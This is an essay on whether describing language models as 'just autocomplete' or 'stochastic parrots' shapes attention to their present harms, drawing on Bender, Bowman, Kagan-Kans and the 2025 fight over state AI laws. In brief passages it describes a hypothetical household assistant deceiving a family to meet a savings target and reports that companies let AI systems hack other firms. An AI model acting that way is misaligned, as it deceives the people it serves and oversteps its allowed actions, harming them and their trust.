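# How calling language models "just autocomplete" affects attention to the harms they cause now

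## What it means to call a language model "just autocomplete"

A large language model is a program that produces text. Developers build it by fitting it to a very large body of existing writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products that run on such models. Some people describe these products as emerging minds, while others call them "glorified autocomplete" or "stochastic parrots". *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (Ball, 2024) describes "glorified autocomplete" as the critics' refrain, and "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper on the dangers of large models. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) points out that several of these phrases began as narrower arguments and became general theories only when people reused them elsewhere.

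Both phrases are capability-deflating framings, meaning descriptions, accurate or not, that make a language model sound less capable. People disagree about how such framings affect public attention. Lawmakers may conclude that language models are too trivial to regulate, but people may also be more likely to blame harm on the companies that sell the models than on the models themselves. Judging between these views requires knowing what "just autocomplete" means, and the phrase combines several claims.

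### How next-token prediction works

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and swaps each piece for a number. The model takes the sequence of numbers and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, an estimate of how likely that token is to come next:

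$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

Suppose a language model is given the prompt "The Earth revolves around the", an example from *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), and its vocabulary holds only "sun", "galaxy" and "moon". Real vocabularies are far larger. Suppose also that the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01, the figures the mathematician Geordie Williamson uses to illustrate a three-token vocabulary in *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026). A separate rule then picks a token. If the rule is to take the most likely token, the output is "sun". If the rule is to draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, "sun" comes out about 89 times in 100 and "moon" about once. In next-token prediction, the software appends each chosen token to the prompt and runs the whole calculation again on the longer text until the answer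 is complete.

The probabilities come from training. Developers feed the model real text and check what probability it gave to the token that came next. The model receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.12 if the next word was "sun" and about 4.6 if it was "moon". Developers then adjust the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty slightly, and repeat this over a huge amount of text.

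The comparison with a phone keyboard suggests a table of which words tend to follow which. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, produced text in roughly that way in 1948. He opened a book at random, read until he found the current word, and wrote down the word after it. This method soon fails because many short, reasonable sequences occur nowhere. Williamson reports that Google found no instance of "tickled an echidna", so a table would have no entry for what follows those three words. A language model still has to give sensible probabilities for the next word, so it must have learned something more general than counts.

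### What later training and tools add

A model that has been through only this process continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper asked GPT-2, an early model without any later training, who was president in 1880. GPT-2 treated the question as a fragment of a history book and continued it, inventing details about "the first president ever to resign under fire".

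After training a model to predict text, developers train it further on examples of requests and good responses, which is called instruction tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs and developers adjust its parameters to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Developers also train newer models to write out intermediate steps before answering. In *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, the blogger Boris the Brave (2026) considers reinforcement learning the biggest reason the usual description misleads, because prediction alone produces only relatively weak models.

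One reader of Piper's column objected that every language model, at every stage, is still a next-token predictor, and that tuning only shifts the probabilities. This correctly describes the output step, and Piper goes too far in calling such statements false. But the shift matters a good deal because it changes what a high probability means, from roughly "text on the internet tends to continue this way" to something closer to "answers that continued this way earned a reward".

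Tools change the system around the model. Software can read part of the output as a command, run a search or a program, and add the result to the prompt for the next prediction. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected a language model to online genetics databases and scored 0.83 on genomics questions, while language models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The comparison covers more than one model, so the tools may not account for the whole gap. The model in GeneGPT still generated all its output by predicting the next token.

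### Why the mechanism sets no ceiling

"It predicts the next word" describes how a language model outputs text. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) compares the model to a thermostat, which one can call "just" a metal strip obeying physical law even though its response to temperature is real and measurable.

Williamson illustrates how hard prediction can be with a page from a graduate textbook on algebraic geometry in which one symbol is hidden. Any mathematician can guess that the symbol names a point, but to say which point with near certainty, the reader has to know some geometry and follow the proof. Predicting the next token can therefore be easy or very hard, depending on the text.

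Evidence from inside the models also shows that a simple training goal can lead to processing in several steps. Keller and Eisenmann describe research that traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Internally, the model went from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The same line of research found that models settled on candidate rhymes before starting a new line of verse. The blogger Scott Alexander draws a parallel with evolution in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, noting that natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, yet a person working through a sum is thinking about neither.

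In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) studied recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one in current products. They proved that optimizing next-token prediction gives a model whose output closely matches the training text over long stretches. No test of bounded complexity that looks at the next *k* tokens can distinguish the model's continuation from the real one. The theorem doesn't show that the output is true, since text can closely resemble its sources and still be false.

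A language model's mechanism sets no limit on its ability, but only testing can show what it can do. The results by late 2026 are hard to reconcile with "just autocomplete" in its dismissive sense. Williamson lists AI results from this year, including a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture and a solution to the forced Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, one of the Clay Millennium problems, and says many working mathematicians now use these systems routinely. The evaluation organisation METR finds that the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need, has been growing exponentially. Models also act on computers with little supervision. For example, Piper had Claude download and install GPT-2 in five minutes while another copy repaired a video game modification. Models still make mistakes, including hallucinations, which are false statements presented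 as fact.

### Mechanism, mind and performance

Calling a language model "just autocomplete" can mean that it produces text by predicting the next token, that it has no understanding or consciousness, or that it cannot do much. People who use the phrase seldom say which they mean.

The claim about mechanism is true, with the additions above, but the claim about mind is unsettled. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines two strategies for debunking the idea that language models have mental states and concludes that both fall short, often because they assume what they set out to show. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) argues that even extraordinary competence "settles surprisingly little" about consciousness. These positions are compatible, because neither how a model produces text nor how good the text is decides whether it has a mind. However, anyone can test a model's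 performance task by task.

Suppose a fraudster uses a model to write e-mails in the style of a victim's bank. The model works by next-token prediction, so the claim about mechanism is true. Suppose it also understands nothing, so the claim about mind is true too. If the e-mails are convincing, the claim about performance is still false, and the victim loses the money whether or not the model understands anything. What the system can do and how often it fails are the most direct evidence of which harms to expect.

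People often mix these claims in public argument. In The Atlantic in 2025, Tyler Austin Harper wrote that language models produce text by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another", and that they do not understand anything. According to Piper, Harper has kept promoting the article as a rebuttal to the view that AI will soon transform employment. Whether AI transforms employment depends on what it can do at work and what employers do with it, and we can't infer either from Harper's statements.

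Performance also depends on the setting, so a description of the model alone would not have predicted how doctors would perform with GPT-4 in two trials. Lin cites a 2024 randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning in which GPT-4, working alone, beat doctors with conventional resources by 16 percentage points. Doctors with access to GPT-4 did only 2 points better than those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In a follow-up trial, doctors and the model assessed each case separately before the model wrote a synthesis, and the doctors' accuracy rose to between 82 and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources.

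### Harm from failure and harm from success

In 2023, David Karpf, a scholar of digital politics, distinguished technologies that do damage because they fail from those that do damage because they work. Stalkers have hidden Apple's AirTag, a small tracker for finding lost keys, in women's bags because it works. Automated welfare systems have hurt people because their data and inferences were bad.

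Language models can cause harm from error, which happens because a system fails, as when an airline's chatbot misinforms a customer. They can also cause harm from competence, which happens because a system works, as when a lonely person comes to depend on a companion chatbot that is always attentive.

Harms also differ in timing. Present harms are those that deployed systems are already causing. *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tokson, Arbel and Lin, 2024) gives the example of software that marks down women's job applications, as Amazon's hiring algorithm did, though that system was not a chatbot. Speculative harms have not yet happened, but people expect them from more capable systems. For example, a future household assistant that runs a family's finances might deceive them to meet a savings target. The boundary between present and speculative harms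 shifts over time. Williamson wrote this autumn that events in 2026 had confirmed the dangers of broadly capable systems.

Calling a language model "just autocomplete" does not play down all of these harms equally. Someone who accepts the description has good reason to expect harm from error, since a machine that produces plausible text will sometimes produce plausible falsehoods. When Karpf asked Google's chatbot Bard to summarise one of his own books, Bard attributed it to another author, with a different subtitle and a made-up summary. The same person has less reason to expect harm from competence, and less still to worry about systems far more capable than today's. The description might therefore redirect attention without reducing it. Karpf, for example, wanted slower development, independent audits and an end to "treating the technology like magic" because he held a low opinion of the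 tools. The tools have since become more capable than he judged them to be, but the case for auditing systems that fail does not depend on his estimate.

The amount of attention people give to AI risks may not be fixed. The distraction argument is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Tokson and colleagues reply that concern about one kind of risk usually helps with the other. For example, red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour from a model, can catch toxic output now and also show how easily someone could manipulate a more dangerous system later. Their reply is political reasoning, and they don't support it with measurements.

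### The ELIZA effect

People can become emotionally dependent on a machine with little ability. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It scanned the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence using a template for that keyword, and fitted the pieces into a stock reply (Weizenbaum, 1966). Given "It seems that you hate me", one template found "you" and "me", dropped everything before "you", and returned "What makes you think I hate you". It would have treated any other verb in place of "hate" the same way. If the program found no keyword, it replied with a remark such as "please go on".

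People confided in Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA even though every deflating claim was true of it. Its mechanism was trivial, it understood nothing, and it could do almost nothing except keep a conversation going. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, on first trying the program, asked him to leave the room, as Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* recounts. In 1976 he wrote that short exposure to the program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to treat simple programs as if they understood is now called the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum argued that users themselves contribute the knowledge and reasoning they credit to the program.

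Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 paper on ELIZA opens with "to explain is to explain away", and he expected readers who learned how the program worked to regard it as a mere curiosity. People who call language models "just autocomplete" often hope for the same result. Weizenbaum's story about his secretary's attachment to ELIZA is one man's recollection, so it cannot show how well explanation protects people. But later writers say the ELIZA effect persists in users who know how the program works. If they are right, calling a model "just autocomplete" is weak protection against attachment.

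### Two rival predictions and a test

According to the underregulation argument, playing down what language models can do leads lawmakers, courts or the public to neglect the models' harms. Lin makes a version of this argument, saying that treating the models as mere parrots understates the risks from unreliability, scale and misuse. Piper suspects that the phrase "just autocomplete" is popular partly because it is reassuring.

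According to the accountability argument, calling a model mere software keeps responsibility on the company behind it. In an interview that Smithsonian magazine quotes, the psychiatrist Jodi Halpern said of companion chatbots, "They're products, not professionals." She objected that people form strong attachments to systems that lack the ethical training or oversight to handle those attachments. A company can benefit more when people see its model as more than software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, according to Lin, a tribunal rejected the suggestion that a chatbot could itself be responsible for misinformation and held the airline liable.

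Where people come to see language models as "just autocomplete", rules will be weaker, lawsuits will fail and the public will worry less if the underregulation argument is right. If the accountability argument is right, companies will find it harder to shift the blame. The framing may also change nothing, because existing law, money and party politics determine these outcomes first.

Deciding between them takes more than finding the phrase in a debate. In each case one has to ask whether someone merely voiced the framing, whether a law, a ruling or a measured public attitude relied on it, and whether the outcome would have been different without it. Reliance can be seen in a statute's text, a court's reasoning, or a survey that measures both what people believe about AI and what they want done about it. It is much harder to establish that the framing changed the outcome. The best evidence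 would be an experiment that assigns descriptions at random, or a judge's explicit statement that the ruling depends on the framing. *Moffatt* probably falls short of that standard, because an airline that had printed the same misinformation in a leaflet would presumably have lost too.

Scientific publishing shows how the test applies to written rules. In a policy that Lin quotes, the Association for Psychological Science warns that language models can generate content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". This deflating framing appears in the policy itself, so it counts as relied on. Yet under the policies Lin examines, authors have to do more, such as disclose AI use and check citations, which is the opposite of what the underregulation argument predicts. The framing was probably not decisive, since an editor who thought the models brilliant would also want disclosure.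 The rules have also had little visible effect. In one analysis that Lin cites, about 70% of journals had adopted AI policies, mostly disclosure requirements, but authors rarely disclosed anything, and AI-assisted writing was about as common in journals with a policy as in those without one.

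## The "Stochastic Parrots" paper and the dispute over understating what models can do

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), who made "stochastic parrot" famous, wanted developers to slow down. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, they asked whether language models could be too big and answered with a long list of costs and harms. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist known for work on AI ethics. Their coauthors were Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Even a hostile reader can accept much of the list. Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, suggests that the paper should have been at least two papers, one raising valid concerns about AI and another making a claim about parrots that is either irrelevant or wrong. Some of the concerns depend on that claim more than others.

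### Which harms depend on the parrot claim

"Stochastic Parrots" describes a stochastic parrot as a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training data, using probabilities about how the pieces combine, "but without any reference to meaning". Several of the harms the paper lists would be just as bad if this description were false. One is the environmental effect of the energy used in training. The paper cites an estimate that one training procedure, which included an automated search for a better design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. It also asks whether it is fair that people in the Maldives suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models when nobody is building similar ones for their language, Dhivehi.

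The training text is another source of harm. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. When developers filtered another large dataset, they removed every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them sexual, and Bender and colleagues expected this to weaken the influence of online spaces that LGBTQ people had built for themselves. A model trained on slanted text will reproduce the slant whether or not it understands the text. Personal data is an even clearer example. Researchers had shown how to extract personal information from a model's training data, and the method worked better on larger models. "Stochastic Parrots" notes that this risk "doesn't hinge on seeming coherence".

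Other harms arise because people read fluent text as someone's considered statement. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post, which said "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. Software with some grasp of meaning could also produce a fluent mistranslation, as human interpreters sometimes do. "Stochastic Parrots" warns that synthetic text can enter conversations "without any person or entity being accountable for it". This is an early version of the accountability argument, and it applies however capable the model is.

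The paper also covers harms that get worse as models write better. Two researchers had prompted GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, to write as a conspiracy theorist. Bender and colleagues warned that extremist groups could fill message boards with such posts and make recruits feel that many people agreed with them. They also mentioned services that write students' term papers.

One complaint in "Stochastic Parrots" does depend on the claim that language models are parrots. "Stochastic Parrots" argued that researchers were wasting effort by using large models to beat tests of language understanding, because "no actual language understanding is taking place" and the high scores might lead nowhere. The results of the past five years suggest that the models were learning something useful and that the effort was well spent. But this complaint was about how scientists spend their time, and the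 harms to the public didn't depend on it.

"Stochastic Parrots" called for more oversight of language models. It recommended that developers collect only as much data as they can document, report their energy use, and hold "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. It also asked whether developers could watermark synthetic text and whether policy could regulate its use.

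### What the argument about meaning predicts

The theory behind the parrot came from an earlier paper. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, where NLU stands for natural language understanding, define the form of language as anything one can observe of it, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between expressions and the intentions that people use them to convey:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

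Here *E* is the set of expressions, *I* is the set of communicative intents, and *M* contains each pair (*e*, *i*) in which someone can use *e* to convey *i*. Understanding means recovering *i* from *e*. Intents concern something outside language, even if it is only a bank account or an imaginary world. A model trained only on text is given expressions but not intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it "cannot in principle" learn meaning, however much text it gets.

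They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies from patterns alone, and one day cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote such things, and A may well find the answer sensible. But when a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the same request for help, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

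This implies very little about how well models perform. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, accepts the central claim under some definitions of meaning, then describes a translation program that has built a rich internal model of the world from text and uses it for every sentence. On Bender and Koller's definition, the program still works without meaning because its model came entirely from language, yet its translations might be excellent. Bender and Koller similarly concede that if programs trained only on separate bodies of text in two languages matched ordinary translation systems, accurate translation would not require understanding.

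The octopus story does contain a forecast about performance, however, and the forecast was wrong. "Climbing towards NLU" predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, and gave building a coconut catapult as an example of what the system's internal representations could not support. Gyges replies that some models trained only on text can explain how to build a catapult, and that benchmarks full of practical questions confirm the general ability. Gyges also calls the argument true by definition, so that no observation could refute it. That complaint can't apply to the forecast, which observation did refute. It can apply only to the paper's definition of meaning, which implies nothing about whether a model can explain how to build a catapult.

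The argument also does not cover current products. Bender and Koller limit it to systems trained only to predict strings, and they allow that photographs, or tests that pair a program with its expected output, could supply part of the connection to the world that such systems lack. Developers now train models on images and sound, and reward them for writing code that runs. Whether this amounts to understanding again depends on how the word is defined.

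### Bowman's warning about underclaiming

Other researchers nevertheless cited Bender and Koller as if they had measured what models can do. Bowman, then at New York University, found one paper that cited them for the claim that meaning cannot be learned from form and then proposed a new training technique, which would not help if such learning were impossible. He calls this "underclaiming", meaning scholarly claims implying that the best current systems are significantly less capable than they are.

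Stale results were another source of it. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested programs on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions about short passages. They then altered the passages automatically in a way that fooled the programs but not people. The usual score on this test, F1, compares the words in the program's answer with the words in a reference answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

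*P* is the share of the program's words that appear in the reference answer, and *R* is the share of the reference answer's words that the program found. If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the program answers "Marie Curie in Paris", *P* is one half, *R* is 1 and F1 is about 0.67, or 67 on a scale of 100. Bowman sets the best system from the 2017 study beside two later models:

| System | Year | F1, original passages | F1, altered passages |
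|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (ensemble) | 2017 | 81 | 39 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 |

In two years, the gap between the models' scores on the altered passages and a perfect score shrank from 61 points to 31. The weakness remained, since XLNet still lost 20 points when the passages were changed. Yet an award-winning 2020 paper still cited the 2017 experiment for a statement about "current deep learning systems". Readers of the later citations would have learned about the weakness but not how quickly it was shrinking.

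Such mistakes are easy to make because research moves slowly. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers that analysed pretrained models at a major 2021 conference on language technology. None examined a model released since summer 2019, and five examined only BERT, which Google released in 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. On one small test of common-sense reasoning, BERT scored slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model of nearly the same design, reached 96%. The sample shows how researchers can fall behind the models they study without anyone exaggerating, though ten papers is not many, and a study of an old model doesn't mislead readers who notice which model it is about.

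Bowman criticises the parrots paper too. Part of its evidence that models understand nothing came from test data that researchers had filtered using other models. If a test keeps only the questions that a certain model gets wrong, that model will score zero and similar models will do badly, whatever their ability. This filter used weak models, so the effect was less extreme, but Bowman thinks it could still distort scores by an arbitrary amount. His objection doesn't apply to some other evidence. Bender and Koller cite an experiment in which BERT did well on a test of reasoning, but its results fell to chance once researchers added negated versions of the examples so that particular words no longer indicated the answer.

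He proposes a rule of thumb that anyone who reports a model's failure on a test should make clear what kind of model it was, whether it is significantly weaker than the best available, and whether someone set up the test to trick it or a model like it.

The paper's larger claim is that underclaiming makes present harms harder to stop. Suppose critics of a biased program for screening job applicants stress its limitations, hoping employers will drop it. An employer can see that the program serves the employer's purposes, and it treats other people unfairly, not the employer. When the critics insist that the program doesn't understand language, the employer decides they don't know what they are talking about and stops listening before they get to the discrimination, which they are right about.

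Bowman argues for this mechanism but does not measure it. Credibility may not be the main obstacle, because a company that profits from a screening program has reasons to ignore even critics who describe its abilities accurately. One could test the idea by showing managers the same evidence of bias, telling half of them that the software understands nothing, and seeing which group changes its practice. The mechanism also matters only when critics need to persuade the employer, and a regulator with the power to inspect the program doesn't need to. The backfire seems plausible where critics can rely only on persuasion, as they mostly had to in 2021.

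He also worried about systems that did not exist yet. He expected progress over "many years or decades", though it came faster than that, and he thought it would bring upheaval in education, medicine and law and make mass surveillance more effective. He thought it would be difficult to prepare for these changes while experts played down how far the technology had come.

### Software that does not work, and the distraction argument

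Bowman agreed that hype also does damage, because it can encourage people to deploy unreliable systems where mistakes have serious consequences. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Deborah Raji and colleagues, treats this as the main problem. Raji and colleagues argue that people who debate AI policy tend to discuss whether using a system is ethical and assume that it works, when often it doesn't. They say the label "AI" invites inflated claims, and that many of the "intelligent" systems public agencies use rest on simple rules written by hand. They also cite a study of policy discussions which found that policymakers often define AI by how human-like it is, and which concluded that this could lead them to give less priority to issues "more grounded in reality".

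These warnings conflict less than they seem to, because Bowman was writing about language models, whose abilities were growing quickly, while Raji and colleagues cover anything a vendor sells as AI. Habitually understating what AI can do will mislead people about convincing scam e-mails, and overstating it will mislead them about a benefits system that wrongly cuts off payments.

Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Bender argue from a low estimate of language models that regulators should focus on the harms AI causes now. Their Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, appeared in print in early 2024 as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". They begin with present harms, including wrongful arrests, spreading surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and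 health care. They then cite two events from 2023: hundreds of industry leaders signed a statement on "the risk of extinction from AI", and that summer AI companies gave the White House voluntary commitments, which Hanna and Bender call toothless. They compare language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls" that neither understand nor reason, so they regard a machine takeover as a fantasy. They say corporate research that takes this idea seriously serves to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

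The comparison with a Magic 8 Ball has not held up, given what models have since proved and built. The recommendation does not depend on it, because wrongful arrests deserve attention whatever one thinks about extinction. But the distraction argument needs evidence that attention is scarce enough for a hearing on extinction to displace one on wrongful arrests. Hanna and Bender offer the voluntary commitments as evidence, but companies that write their own promises would probably have written weak ones on any subject. Tokson and colleagues hold the opposite, that the two concerns support each other, and survey experiments have since tested the question.

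Gyges objects that people who deny language models are useful cannot deal with the harm the models do when they work well, such as when students hand in machine-written essays or the Chinese government uses models of minority languages for surveillance. Hanna and Bender come close to that denial, but some of the harms they list come from AI working well. Deepfake pornography hurts people because the images are convincing, and film studios wanted AI replicas of actors because the replicas might be good enough to use. But most of their examples of this kind involve images and faces. When they write about language models, they focus mainly on errors, bias and the labour behind the product, so Gyges is partly right.

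By September 2026, one could restate the distraction argument without dismissing future risk. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), by Branko Marcetic, retells a CNN report about a US military analyst who used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot invented components of a nuclear weapons programme, and US planes had taken off for an operation to board the ship before officials found the mistake. Marcetic blames trust in "flawed, error-ridden technology". An analyst who thought of the chatbot as autocomplete would have been more likely to check the cargo. But the article also reports that 95% of college students now use AI for their assignments, a harm that exists because the software writes passable essays.

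### The charge that the left treats AI as fake

In early 2026 the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans made a charge like Bowman's against the political left. His Transformer article, *The left is missing out on AI*, collects examples of what he calls the autocomplete view. The writer Cory Doctorow calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine", The Nation compares what AI knows to what a calculator knows, and a social media post explaining that ChatGPT "autocompletes sentences" drew more than 70,000 likes. Kagan-Kans traces the view to Bender and thinks most people who repeat it have mistaken a philosophical position about meaning for a measurement of ability. He says the political result is that "if AI is fake, nothing needs to be done except dispel the myth". His best example is the magazine n+1, which predicted in autumn 2025 that the AI bubble would burst and that progress, already slowing, would stall.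 Three much stronger models came out within weeks, and anyone who had believed the prediction would have seen little reason to prepare.

Quotations picked by a critic can show that a view exists but not what it led people to do, and some of these suggest the opposite effect. Doctorow also warns that bosses are firing productive workers and replacing them with "janky AI", and Bender and Hanna wrote in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that AI will not replace people's jobs but will make them a lot worse. Kagan-Kans finds this incoherent, arguing that management can't fill a job with something that doesn't work. But an employer who believes the sales pitch can fire a worker even if the AI can't do the job. In a podcast, *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), the technology journalist Brian Merchant, who has interviewed hundreds of workers, similarly describes bosses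 using AI as leverage to deskill and destabilise them.

The charge is stronger when it concerns what left-wing proposals omit. Kagan-Kans asks what shape a universal basic income should take if people come to need one, and whether treaties could slow a race to superintelligence. People who expect AI to be janky software have no reason to work on these questions, and will propose rules about layoffs, data and surveillance instead. He also exempts many politicians, which leaves magazines and universities as the main targets. Senator Bernie Sanders warns about AI, and Alex Bores, a New York legislator, says constituents come to him worried about its capabilities.

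In *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, Merchant (2026) answers that most Americans are more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, that local coalitions are blocking data centres, and that laws to restrain AI have found majority support in states such as New York, Colorado and California. He credits much of this to left-liberal criticism of AI's effects on workers, energy supplies and artists. He suspects that people who accuse the left of ignorance want to change the terms of the debate. His examples refute the idea that the left proposes nothing, but they don't show that calling models autocomplete helped. Hollywood's actors and writers struck in 2023 partly to stop executives from using AI to undermine their jobs, which suggests that they saw it as a serious threat. Merchant also grants that AI executives themselves did much to frighten the public.

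Catherine Bracy has more direct experience of lobbying. Her organisation, TechEquity, heads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups that press for AI rules in California. In *The Critics are Right*, she mostly sides with Kagan-Kans. She confirms that many people on the left believe hype has fooled the public, and calls the instinct to dismiss AI "a real political liability". Yet her coalition has made progress while working on the assumption that AI will have profound effects. So the dismissive view did not stop these groups from acting, and they did not need it to act. She blames their difficulties on a shortage of money and on a habit of talking about "algorithmic bias" when the public is worried about children, relationships and the dignity of work. Where public opinion has moved their way, she thinks the industry's own conduct is much of the reason.

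The New York Times' *The left need sharper AI politics* offers another explanation for the left's thin programmes on AI. The columnist complains that left-wing alternatives exist "mostly as signalling without much of an agenda behind them", and expects no full programme until AI changes the economy more drastically. If that is right, these programmes depend more on economic change than on how people describe the technology.

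By September, Merchant was hard to describe as a deflationist. In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, Merchant (2026) still rejects the idea that AI will exterminate humanity, but he calls the technology sophisticated and writes that companies have allowed their systems to hack other firms. He holds the companies responsible because people "programmed, calibrated, and directed" the systems, an accountability argument that doesn't depend on a low estimate of what the systems can do. He also thinks that fear of extinction may strengthen the movement against big technology companies, the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts.

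### The 2025 fight over state AI laws

A hard test of Kagan-Kans's charge came before he published it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. On 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

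The contest was closer than the margin suggests. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* quotes the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who explains that Republican leaders wanted a unanimous vote to reunite the party before it voted on the whole bill. The outcome depended largely on Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, who had agreed to a weaker pause with Senator Ted Cruz. According to coverage that the Economic Security Project collected, advocacy groups then attacked the deal for a loophole that would remove Tennessee's protections for children and artists, and Blackburn backed out.

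Groups on the left did much of the organising against the AI moratorium. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive campaign group, led a coalition of more than 140 organisations and reports that its campaigns drove over 100,000 people to warn Congress. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* also lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and the conservative Heritage Foundation among the opponents. Nguyen, in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, stresses the role of Steve Bannon, the former adviser to Donald Trump.

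The influence of the parrot view is harder to find. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, spoke of the opposition as "us". But CalMatters (2025) reports that the Republicans who broke with their party did so over fears of realistic deepfake videos, lost jobs and an attack on states' rights. Deepfakes do harm because models are good at making them, and the concern about states' rights has nothing to do with how capable a model is. Critics who play down what models can do belonged to the winning coalition, but nothing in these accounts suggests that their description of the technology changed a vote.

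The episode is still evidence against the claim that such critics propose nothing, as is the effort by Gebru, Hanna and others in 2023 to keep general-purpose models within the European Union's AI law. Kagan-Kans could reply that blocking a bad law is not a programme. Kak partly agrees: "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want". But the coalition stayed strong. In December 2025 Republican leaders tried to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill and gave up, as Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* reports.

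Supporters of the moratorium did not play AI down. Adam Thierer, a fellow at a free-market think tank, told an interviewer that he had suggested the idea in a 2024 paper and modeled it on a 1998 law that barred state and local taxes on internet transactions. R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back* quotes his reaction to the moratorium's defeat. He expected it to deprive Americans of "the fruits of the computational revolution" and weaken the country against foreign adversaries. A senator who thought language models were only autocomplete would have had little reason to find that persuasive.

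## European and New York rules that depend on how much the software does

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended use. A system meant for a sensitive purpose, such as choosing between job applicants, would count as high-risk, and its maker would have to meet strict requirements, including traceability and human oversight. Makers of most other software would have few new duties.

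General-purpose models fit this scheme badly. A company that sells access to a language model doesn't specify whether customers should use it to write birthday poems or reject job applicants. If only declared purposes count, the model has no sensitive purpose, so the strict rules don't apply to the company that built it. Lawmakers could leave such models out, treat them all as high-risk because some customer might use them for hiring, or write separate rules for them.

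### The lobbying over general-purpose models

OpenAI wanted its models kept out of the high-risk category. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, drew on documents that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022 and, according to the official record, were concerned that general-purpose systems would become high-risk by default. That September, the company sent officials a seven-page white paper. In it, OpenAI argued that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but added that the model had capabilities that people could employ in high-risk uses.

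OpenAI argued that a model without a specific use does not yet pose the kind of danger the law was meant to address, not that GPT-3 was too weak to matter. Microsoft and Google had similarly argued that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that deliberately apply AI to a high-risk use. The white paper also opposed an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if it generated text or images that people could mistake for authentic human work. That amendment would have covered language models because they write well. OpenAI said that rules on labelling AI-generated content would be enough.

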